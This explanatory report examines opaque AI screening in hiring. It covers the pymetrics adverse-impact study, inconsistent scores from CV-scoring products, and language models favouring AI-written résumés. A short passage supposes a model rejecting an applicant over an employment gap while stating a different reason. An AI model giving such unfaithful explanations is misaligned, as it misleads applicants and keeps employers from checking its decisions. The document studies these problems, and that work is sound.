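# Opaque AI Decisions in Hiring, Credit and Financial Forecasting

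## What can be checked in a screening system, and what cannot

A screening system is software that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects people or cases before or instead of human review. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. Similar models forecast prices for investors. Many of these systems and models learned their behaviour from past examples, so no programmer wrote down the rule they apply. The people who run one can usually see its inputs and outputs, but often cannot tell which factors produced an output. This is called opacity. The Government of British Columbia explains the term "black box" with the example of a résumé ranker. Recruiters can review the ranked list, but they cannot tell which parts of each application mattered most.

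*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools and that most of them rely on the same few outside vendors. Companies also receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, which partly explains the tools' appeal. The 90% figure does not distinguish employers who let software reject applicants from those who use it to rank them, so it is better evidence of how common the tools are than of how many rejections they decide.

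### The network that steered by the grass

An early and unusually well documented case of a model with a hidden rule comes from driving. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from a person's driving. A neural network is a program built from simple units joined by connections of varying strength. This one was tiny, with just under 4,000 connections. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* explained that a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed 960 input units, which fed 4 middle units, which fed 30 output units ranging from sharp left to sharp right. For each image, the program compared its steering with the driver's and adjusted the connections to reduce the difference. About four minutes of human driving was enough to train it.

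One version of the network trained on two miles of divided highway and then drove the van about four miles by itself. When it came to a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, it swerved so hard that the safety driver had to step in. Throughout the training stretch there had been grass to the left of the road, and the size of the grass patch in the corner of the image was a good guide to the van's position. The network had come to depend on the grass, which was missing on the bridge.

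Pomerleau had three pieces of evidence for this. He measured steering error on 180 test images and found that it more than doubled on the 32 that contained a guardrail. He compared two nearly identical images, one with a guardrail and one without, and the steering went badly wrong on the one with the guardrail. He also found that the network's connections were strong in the upper corners of the image and mostly weak in the centre and bottom. According to a later account, Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), he found the cause only after extensively testing the network's responses.

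Pomerleau found that a standard remedy at the time, adding random noise to the training images, made the steering worse because it blurred the lane markings and left the grass as the clearest feature. Painting artificial objects into the images, mostly near the edges, worked because it made the periphery an unreliable cue. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, until the road changed width.

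He also doubted that more driving would have fixed the problem. Bridges are rare, so a network can lower its total error by using the grass everywhere, even if this causes large errors on the few images with bridges. Nearly the same argument applies to hiring.

### From a résumé to a yes or no

Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, differ each time. The network then produces a score, and a person chooses the threshold for it. An applicant who scores 0.64 gets an interview if the employer invites everyone above 0.60, but not if the threshold is 0.65. The threshold is easy to look up, but the score needs explaining.

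A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a vendor's software gives the model a résumé and a job description and asks whether to invite the applicant, yes or no. The model might assign "yes" a probability of 0.58 and "no" 0.40, with the remaining 0.02 spread over all other tokens. The software then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws at random, the same résumé gets a "no" about four times in ten.

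Always choosing the most likely token removes most of that variation, but not necessarily all of it. Computers round off when they add many numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one is chosen. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, one different word early on can change the text that follows. Vendors may also update the model behind a product.

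Written reasoning of this sort is called chain of thought. Together with any explanation given after the decision, it makes up the model's stated reasons. The model produces these token by token, like the rest of its text. The chain of thought affects the answer, because the words already written become part of the input for the next one. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that it mentions everything that influenced the decision, so stated reasons may not resolve the opacity. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that influenced the decision and no others. A model could reject an applicant over a gap in employment and write "limited leadership experience", which may be true of the applicant but not the reason for the rejection.

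### Two rules that pick the same people

Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants, 300 of whom it hired. All 300 had at least five years' experience and no break in employment. The other 700 all had less than five years' experience and at least one break. A model trained on these records could learn the rule "five years' experience" or the rule "no break in employment", since both match the firm's decisions on all 1,000 records. Testing the model on 200 records set aside from training, as developers normally do, would not show which rule it had learned, because the two rules agree on those records as well.

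A woman with eight years' experience, interrupted by ten months of parental leave, would get an interview under the first rule but not under the second. Nobody could tell from the accuracy figure whether she would get one.

Real records are never this clean, and a real model would more likely learn a blend of the two rules. A few people with career breaks in the data would help a little. But if such people are rare, a model can get them all wrong and still score very well on average, as in Pomerleau's point about bridges.

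Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, trained on ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the tool neutral to the terms they had found, but they could not be sure it would not use other proxies for gender. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

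### Testing results

Outcome tests check only a system's results. Measuring accuracy is one such test, and comparing selection rates by group is another. In US employment law, these rates are usually compared using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a system recommends 100 of 200 men (50%) and 35 of 100 women (35%), the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. Under guidelines adopted by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the federal agency for job discrimination, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact.

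The guidelines allow exceptions to this rule. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. If the example had only 10 women and 3 were recommended, the ratio would be 0.6. One more recommendation would raise it to 0.8, which meets the threshold.

A low ratio is not conclusive, because the employer can defend the procedure by validating it, for instance with data showing that its scores predict job performance. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. But a study that correlates scores with performance is itself an outcome test, and the two rules in the invented example could pass it equally well.

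If the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not expect the employer to examine each stage. So a screening tool whose recommendations favor some groups can go unexamined if later interviews offset the imbalance.

The guidelines' legal standing is shaky at the moment, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions inside the Justice Department, concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's plan to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which added that other agencies could continue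 to apply the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring, on the ground that liability for neutral-looking policies with unequal effects will outlast the guidelines.

### Changing one detail, and looking inside

A paired-input test can show whether a specific detail changes a decision, which rates cannot show. The tester runs the system on two inputs that differ only in that detail, here the same résumé with and without the ten months of leave. If the decision differs over enough reruns to rule out chance, the detail made the difference. One pair of runs is not enough for a language model that draws its answers at random, but 58 "yes" answers in 100 runs without the leave and 31 in 100 with it would be hard to dismiss as chance.

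The result holds for that résumé and that job but may not hold for others. The larger weakness is that testers find only the effects of what they think to vary. Pomerleau thought to test guardrails because of what he had seen at a bridge. Feature attribution, which divides a score into contributions from each input (Shapley values are the best-known version), covers more inputs, but it too describes how outputs depend on inputs and does not explain the steps in between.

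Inspecting activations comes after those steps and can reveal a dependence that nobody had thought to test. In a second case of this kind from Pomerleau, a network drove well along a dirt road in one direction but lurched from side to side in the other. Analysis of its middle units showed that it had only weak detectors for the road and relied heavily on a ditch, which was on the opposite side on the way back. For large models, researchers often add a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that re-expresses the activations as features people can sometimes name. Even if they find a feature for "employment gap", researchers still have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes to establish that the model used it.

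It is hard to say how much of a large model's computation can be understood by tracing its internal steps. Researchers at Anthropic who tried this on a Claude model wrote in March 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours. A résumé with a job description is much longer. These figures are more than a year and a half old and may well understate what present methods can do.

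### Who can run which check

Different companies can check different parts of a screening system. The company that develops the language model has the weights and can record activations, but it doesn't normally have the hiring records. A vendor that builds a screening product on the model can test as many pairs as it likes and compare results across all its clients, but if it rents the model from another company, it usually can't inspect the weights or activations.

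The employer sees even less. In the arrangement that Stanford HAI describes, the vendor's models process each application and the employer receives a label, "recommend" or "do not recommend". The employer can calculate impact ratios from those labels and its own applicant records, which the EEOC guidelines expect it to keep by sex, race and ethnic group. Those categories don't include parental leave, so a rule against employment breaks would show up in the ratios only to the extent that one sex takes more breaks.

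Applicants can check very little because they see only their own results. An applicant could apply twice with one detail changed, but a single pair of results proves little if the system can give different answers to the same application.

People could remove some of these barriers if they chose to, but they could not remove others. *How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity that call for different remedies. A company or state may keep a system secret on purpose, and then a disclosure law or court order can help. The people affected may lack the technical skill to read what is disclosed, and then they need training or an expert. Opacity can also come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful, and neither disclosure nor a competent reader removes that. Pomerleau had written his program and had full access to it, but he still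 had to run experiments to understand fewer than 4,000 connections. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), US agencies acknowledge that the workings of some automated systems are unclear even to their developers.

Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, is among those who don't find this opacity very worrying. He told Scientific American that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. That's a fair point about recruiters, whose explanations may not reflect how they actually decided either. But a quirk in a widely sold model can affect an applicant at one employer after another, rather than at a single office as a recruiter's would.

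### What "confused" can mean

When a screening system gives an odd answer, people tend to call it confused, which can refer to at least three different problems. Two of them are model uncertainty and instability. A model is uncertain when it spreads its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, as with 0.51 and 0.49 rather than 0.97 and 0.03. A system is unstable when it gives different answers to the same input on different runs. The two often occur together, because random sampling turns a near-even split into changing decisions. But software that always picks the most likely token can be uncertain without being unstable. It may return "yes" fifty times in a row on a split of 0.51 to 0.49, and an employer who sees only the label would take it for a firm recommendation.

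Rerunning the model and checking its probabilities may not reveal a misread résumé. Suppose the program that extracts text from a two-column résumé attaches the wrong dates to a job, so the model receives a four-year gap the applicant never had. The model may then return "no" with a probability of 0.97 on every run. To find the error, someone has to compare the extracted text with the original document. Abstention, where the system declines to decide or passes the case to a person, is a sensible response to a near-even split, but a system that abstains only when its probabilities are close would still reject this résumé.

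## pymetrics: balanced overall, unequal position by position

Hiring vendors seldom let outsiders study their records. pymetrics, which scores job applicants on how they play online games, let researchers study its records under a contract that gave it no power to change or veto the findings. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4.2 million applications, all scored by pymetrics, that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company's recommendations looked fairly even across racial groups overall but were uneven in many individual positions.

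### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. The software recorded their play as a set of numbers called gameplay features. pymetrics kept these for 330 days and reused them if the same person applied to another of its clients, so a bad session could also hurt later applications.

For each client's role, the company trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 people who already held the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database, based on how they played. The classifier then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 were labeled "recommend". A high score meant that an applicant played like the current staff. The study had no measure of how well anyone worked, so it couldn't show whether playing that way makes people good at the job.

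On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the line. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, reasoning that no recruiter could read the 2,404 applications an average position drew. That is plausible, but they had no record of what employers did with the labels, and some clients saw three or five bands instead of two.

### One total, or hundreds of separate results

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published selection rates for many positions pooled together and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from a larger dataset. The software recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the guidelines' 0.8 threshold.

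They then repeated the calculation for each position, since the guidelines concern particular jobs at particular employers. They flagged a position if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
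| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column corrects for chance, since testing hundreds of positions will flag some by luck alone. The authors used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard that aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, or about 4 of the 82 for Black applicants. But they think the uncorrected results may matter just as much when a regulator investigates a single employer.

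The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions that had at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. The other 974 of the 1,746 positions had fewer, so nobody knows how many of them would have failed.

The flagged positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986) and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants (115,317). These figures include people the software recommended, so they overstate how many lost out. If the software had recommended every group in those positions at the rate of the most recommended group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have gone through, or 7.5% of all their applications, and 29,320 more from Asian applicants, or 3.8%.

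These results are based on the 40% of applicants who stated their race. The authors expect the true number of people affected to be higher, because they could not count the rest. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race apply to different jobs from those who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States (London was the most common city), so some of these positions may not fall under US law.

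### How a gap disappears in the total

Suppose a vendor screens for a finance job and a warehouse job, and each job gets 100 Black and 100 White applicants. For the finance job, the software recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White ones. For the warehouse job, it recommends 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the White ones. Over both jobs, it recommends 100 of the 200 applicants in each group, so the impact ratio is 1. Yet the ratio for Black applicants to the finance job is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67, and the ratio for White applicants to the warehouse job is the same. The higher recommendation rate for Black applicants to the warehouse job doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

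Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, gave these two kinds of job as an example in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A* and said the data showed roughly this pattern. But full reversals seem to have been rare, since only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants after correction. Dilution probably contributed more to the overall balance. Suppose ten jobs each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants. If nine of them recommend half of each group and the tenth recommends 30 Black and 50 White applicants, the pooled ratio is 0.96, even though the tenth job's ratio is 0.60.

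Most of the adverse impact was not visible even when results were totaled by occupation. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose overall ratio fell below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants, and it contained only about ten of the positions tested. In computing and mathematics, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one position in six showed adverse impact against them after correction. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but Bommasani and colleagues report that the worked example in its guidance appears to merge data across positions and employers. An audit that followed the example could miss adverse impact in individual positions.

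### The test that the models had passed

pymetrics did check its models for adverse impact before it used them. In 2021, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, reported on an audit of those checks, which pymetrics paid for. The company ran each new model on a test group, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal proportions from each racial and gender group. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, the company rebuilt the model or dropped it. The auditors tried to get a biased model past the check by tampering with the employee data, and they failed.

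Models that passed could still show adverse impact later, probably because the people who apply for a particular job differ from the test group. A model that passes at 0.82 could fall below 0.8 with only a small difference among real applicants. The auditors raised this possibility. The test group came from people who had applied to earlier clients and agreed to state their race, and the auditors couldn't establish how closely it resembled the applicants for any given role. pymetrics said it also tested models on real applicants after deployment and replaced those that failed, but the audit did not cover this.

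The auditors had agreed beforehand not to examine combined groups such as Black women. Bommasani and colleagues did examine them, and found that 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

### What the games may have picked up

The games did not collect players' names, races or genders, and Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the training data contained no demographic details or obvious stand-ins for them, such as zip codes. But when they compared 64 gameplay features across every pair of racial groups, they found significant differences in 17.5% or 33.4% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test.

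Bana guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and she told Smith that caution may look very different in someone at the poverty line and someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects the training examples. If a firm's current staff are not very diverse, a model that favors applicants who play like them could reproduce that lack of diversity. She said the paper has no causal evidence, and Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

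To separate these explanations, someone would have to run paired-input tests on single features, such as the balloon score, and retrain the models on different employees to see whether the gap shrank. This should be fairly easy by machine learning standards, because the models that Wilson and colleagues audited had only 64 inputs and the auditors considered them interpretable. Bommasani and colleagues studied outcomes and did not attempt it. Even if the balloon score caused much of the gap, it would still be unclear whether caution with balloons has anything to do with the job.

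The results also do not show whether any employer broke the law. A low impact ratio is not conclusive, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have met the employers' needs equally well.

### Rejected everywhere

The study also tested the fear that when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, known as algorithmic monoculture, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by many others. In the study, systemic rejection means that an applicant is not recommended for any of the positions they applied to.

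In the simplest case, two companies used the same model. This was true of 42 models, and anyone who applied to both companies within the 330 days would get the same score twice, though few people did. More often, the models differed but used the same stored features, and models that weigh those features similarly will tend to agree.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance alone, so the authors compared the data with a baseline. If decisions for different positions are independent, the chance of being rejected for all of them is the product of their rejection rates. At the average rate of 41.8%, the chance of being rejected for four out of four is 0.418 to the fourth power, or about 3%. In the data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. The authors' baseline is more exact than this calculation because it uses each position's actual rate, and the observed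 share of people rejected everywhere was above it for every number of applications.

Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, a figure news reports widely repeated. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so it describes about 21 of them. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on nearly 36,000 people. But 84% of all applicants applied to only one position, so they could not have been rejected for several.

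For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants who never got a callback was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess in their own data may come from employers using a single vendor.

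The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. If some people are poorly suited to the work they apply for, separate employers using separate methods will also reject them more often than expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this affects their finding on systemic rejection. It remains unknown how much of the excess is due to the shared vendor.

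pymetrics could at least check whether the same people would have done better by applying more widely, because its models always give the same score for the same features. It ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of the models.

Since no one applies to 495 positions, the authors then limited each person to models that might plausibly have assessed them. These were models that had assessed some of the same people as the models that actually assessed that person, and there were 145 per person on average. With random draws from that set, the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The pymetrics models therefore agreed enough that people would need two and a half times as many applications to be nearly sure of one recommendation,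 though they did not permanently exclude anyone in the sample.

These numbers come from one vendor's games, in data that end in 2022. Résumé-screening tools may agree with one another more or less than these models did.

### Does monoculture do harm?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger is smaller than critics suppose, mainly because the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. Suppose three people compete for two jobs at different firms, and both firms rank them A, B, C. The first firm hires A. Since A is no longer available, the second firm hires B. B's rejection by the first firm doesn't lead to rejection by the second, and one person would end up without a job under any arrangement.

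Hedden and Raghavan argue that whether a single algorithm excludes whole groups more often than separate ones depends on the biases one assumes, and they see no obvious reason to prefer one assumption. One biased algorithm is more likely than ninety algorithms with the same bias. But when every firm has its own ranking, a person can come second on all of them and still get nothing, so a group can lose out even if no algorithm ranks its members last.

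Hedden and Raghavan's argument is about who ends up with a job, while the pymetrics data show only who got past a first filter. Kathleen Creel, another of the study's authors, has argued elsewhere that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They are probably right about the total number of people without work, and nothing in the pymetrics study contradicts them on that. But their argument does not affect the finding of adverse impact in particular positions, which would be a problem even if every employer had its own vendor.

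They are less convincing about what applicants can do to improve their prospects. To the objection that a shared score leaves a rejected person no way to do better at the next firm, they reply that this describes a caricature, and that a more attractive system would respond to things like education. But pymetrics came close to the caricature for 330 days at a time, because it reused an applicant's old gameplay, which no course or job completed in the meantime could change.

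Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination is easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of many. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since one vendor's records covered 156 employers. But the researchers had those records only because the company chose to share them.

They do accept that several independent algorithms hold more information about candidates than one. In their simulations, firms that used separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared an ordinary one. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate ones did slightly better still, though they doubt whether anyone could build it in practice.

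The objection they find most compelling is that monoculture discourages exploration. If employers all rely on one source of information, they may keep choosing the kind of candidate who scores well on it and never learn that it was wrong about the others. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random group of applicants through the first filter and see how they fare, which would help whether or not the employers share a vendor. It would also begin to show whether people who play the games like current staff are any better at the work.

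## Two CV-scoring products that gave identical CVs different scores

*Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, reports that two products that score CVs (résumés) gave different scores to identical CVs. The pymetrics models, despite their other faults, always gave the same score for the same gameplay. In early 2026, Privacy International signed up for free trials of both CV-scoring products as an employer, and its own staff applied for the jobs it posted. Manatal tracks and ranks applicants. Talenteria uses OpenAI's language models and automates several steps of recruitment, including video interviews. On Talenteria, the scores differed enough to separate an interview from a rejection.

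### The same CV, ten times

Staff ran the tests in January and February. They posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using descriptions of jobs the group had advertised before. One staff member wrote a plain CV for the legal job and another for the technical job. Each applied as ten candidates with the same CV, one candidate per listing, since real applicants usually apply once. Then all ten candidates applied to the first listing.

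The staff members also tried CVs written by ChatGPT. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), they gave ChatGPT their names, previous jobs and the whole job listing, asked for a CV that used the information in the listing, and submitted the results unedited.

| Product and role | Human-written CV | ChatGPT-written CV |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 | Scores up to 0.44 points apart |
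| Talenteria, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 | 4.57, except for one 4.4 |
| Manatal, technologist | 28% for eight of the ten | As low as 55% and as high as 78% |

Talenteria's scores also varied when all ten candidates applied to a single listing. Manatal looks steadier on the human-written CV, but its two scores for the ChatGPT version were 23 percentage points apart.

The ChatGPT CVs scored higher than the human-written ones on both products and for both roles, although they were obviously incomplete. The technologist's CV, for example, had a placeholder in square brackets instead of a degree. On Talenteria, the lowest score for that CV (4.4) was higher than the highest score for the human-written one (3.3). Privacy International also reports a gap of 3.67 points on Talenteria, but this compares the highest ChatGPT score with the lowest human one, so it overstates the usual difference.

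Staff also sat 16 video interviews with Talenteria's synthetic interviewer and gave the same scripted answers each time. Scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 10. This is weaker evidence of instability because the interviews differed slightly. The software generated different follow-up questions, to which staff always replied that they would have to get back to it. Sometimes it asked a question twice, or asked nothing until staff prompted it.

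### Where the variation could come from

The cause of the variation is unknown, because neither company has explained it and Privacy International could not look inside either product. But variation could arise at several points in a product built on a language model.

The random draw of tokens can change a score as easily as a yes-or-no answer. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.15, "6" a probability of 0.45 and "7" a probability of 0.40, the same CV can get any of the three marks. Software with access to the probabilities could instead report the average mark weighted by probability, 6.25, which would hardly change from run to run.

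A total may also combine several marks. In its reply to Privacy International, Talenteria (2026) wrote that the trial version used broad criteria by default, such as work experience, skills and education. If the product averaged three marks, a one-point change in one would move the total by 0.33. Scores such as 2.83 and 7.23 look like averages of some kind, though Talenteria has not published its formula.

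Variation can enter before the model processes a CV. Manatal's help page *AI Candidate Recommendations* explains that a language model turns each job description into a list of up to ten requirements, some required and some preferred. It does this once per listing, in a version Manatal still calls a beta. If the trial version worked this way, ten identical listings would have produced ten separate lists, and project management could have been required in one and preferred in another. This can't fully explain Talenteria's results, because its scores differed within a single listing.

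In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) set four recent models to always choose the most likely token. They still ran each résumé 20 times to account for the remaining variation between runs.

Some models score résumés much less consistently than others. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, had eight public AI services, running 2025 models, rate invented résumés from 1 to 100. Most gave fairly consistent ratings, and for some the standard deviation of repeated ratings was close to zero. For the slower version of Google's Gemini, on a weak résumé, it was 29.5% of the average rating. Consistent scores were not always a good sign, because some of the services that looked even-handed could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant.

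### What a spread does at a cut-off

Suppose repeated scores for one CV follow a bell curve centered on 6.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the employer rejects anything below 6. That threshold is 0.8 standard deviations below the center, and about 21% of a bell curve lies below that point. So the employer would reject the same CV about one time in five.

These invented numbers are close to what Privacy International saw. Ten draws from a bell curve span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so Talenteria's ranges of 1.73 and 1.4 points suggest standard deviations of roughly 0.56 and 0.45. Two of the ten identical legal officer candidates scored below the threshold of 6.

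The spread in scores matters mostly for applicants near the pass mark. A CV averaging 7.5 would fail about once in 700 submissions, and the technologist's CV, which never scored above 3.3, would have failed every time. A CV below the pass mark can also get through by chance, and one averaging 5.6 would do so about one time in five. An employer could score each CV five times and take the average, which would cut the rejection rate in the example from 21% to about 4%. But averaging won't correct the scores if the model consistently underrates a certain kind of applicant.

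Talenteria lets employers automatically sort candidates by score. Staff set it to reject those below 6, interview those from 6 to 9 and put anyone higher in the "offer" folder. It didn't follow these rules reliably. All the technologist candidates scored below 6, but only two went into the reject folder. Both had scored 2.83, as had others who did not go into it. Three legal officer candidates, the two who should have been rejected and one who had scored 7, went into no folder. Privacy International suspects a technical fault. If so, it was probably an ordinary software bug, which better scoring would not have fixed.

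Choosing a threshold is also hard. Roy and colleagues asked their four models to score 210 invented résumés out of 100 and, separately, to give each résumé a yes or no. The threshold that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it still answered yes every time. An employer using a threshold of 60 could easily have rejected an applicant whom the same model would have shortlisted.

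A score threshold that works today may be wrong after an update. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) had three language models judge the same résumés and found that their final verdicts differed on 39% of the résumés. GPT-5.1 gave higher marks on average than GPT-5.2. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model or new scoring logic. Privacy International points out that two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart might be scored differently, and it could not tell whether updates take effect in the middle of a hiring round.

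### Summaries without the arithmetic

Both products wrote a short assessment of each candidate, and the wording differed between identical candidates. One Talenteria summary included a score of 7 out of 10 and the explanation that the applicant had less than three years of relevant legal experience, while a higher score required seven years. A recruiter could check the applicant's experience against the CV but could not tell how many points the applicant had lost for the shortfall. A Manatal summary listed which requirements a technologist met and which were missing, next to a match of 23%. It included no explanation of why the match was 23% when most of the identical candidates received 28%.

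Staff then added proficiency in Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French or Spanish to the legal officer job's requirements on Manatal, and the candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%. The CV did not list any languages, but the model may have reasonably inferred English from the language it was written in. If the match is roughly the share of requirements met, meeting one more would raise it, for example from three out of five (60%) to four out of six (67%). Manatal lets employers weight requirements, so the rise could also be ten points. These explanations are guesses, and because scores can change on a rerun, one comparison doesn't show that the new requirement caused all of the increase.

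Talenteria's "knockout" questions, which can disqualify a candidate, produced a more specific explanation. Staff asked which programming languages the candidate knew and set the expected answer as Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The candidate named three of the five, along with Rust, SQL and an AI coding tool, and got one star out of four and the label "No match". The software's explanation cited the missing Java and C# and also the languages that were not on the list. Whether or not this explanation was faithful, a recruiter could dispute it, since knowing extra languages shouldn't count against a candidate. Talenteria replied that these questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a license or permission to work in a country. The setup page in the trial did not explain this.

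### When style changes the score

Talenteria denies that it favors CVs because AI wrote them. The company wrote that a CV tailored to a job description may look like a better match because it contains more of the description's words. That could well explain Privacy International's result. ChatGPT had the full listing to work from, while the human-written CVs were bare lists of education and jobs, so the test can't separate the effect of AI writing from that of tailoring.

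*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models favour résumé summaries they wrote themselves. It used 2,245 real résumés from before language models were in wide use. Several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between that summary and the original without seeing a job description. The study measured bias as how much more often a model picked its own summary than the human one. After adjustment for measurable differences in the writing, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points for the larger models. GPT-4o had the largest gap, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%.

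Writing quality is hard to adjust for, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge samples. The three models in this check kept choosing their own summaries even where people preferred the human-written one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

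GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, so "self-preference" may not be quite the right name for a bias that looks more like a preference for a certain polished style. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30%, though small models may also be worse at recognizing a good candidate.

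Style probably matters most when candidates are otherwise close. The qualifications in Xu and colleagues' pairs were identical by design. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared résumés that differed in relevant qualifications, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs. They also found that models were not necessarily more accurate when judging résumés they had generated themselves.

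Smaller models do much worse. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that rewording or reformatting invented résumés without changing the facts changed the outcome of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model. Some of those candidates were equally qualified, and breaking a tie counted as a change, so not every change made the better candidate lose.

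Hedging can also lower an applicant's score. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers to 100 interview questions. The answers in each pair had the same content, but one used hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven language models rated them on a five-point scale. The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, about a fifth lower (the paper's figure of 25.6% is relative to the lower score). All seven models rated the confident answers higher.

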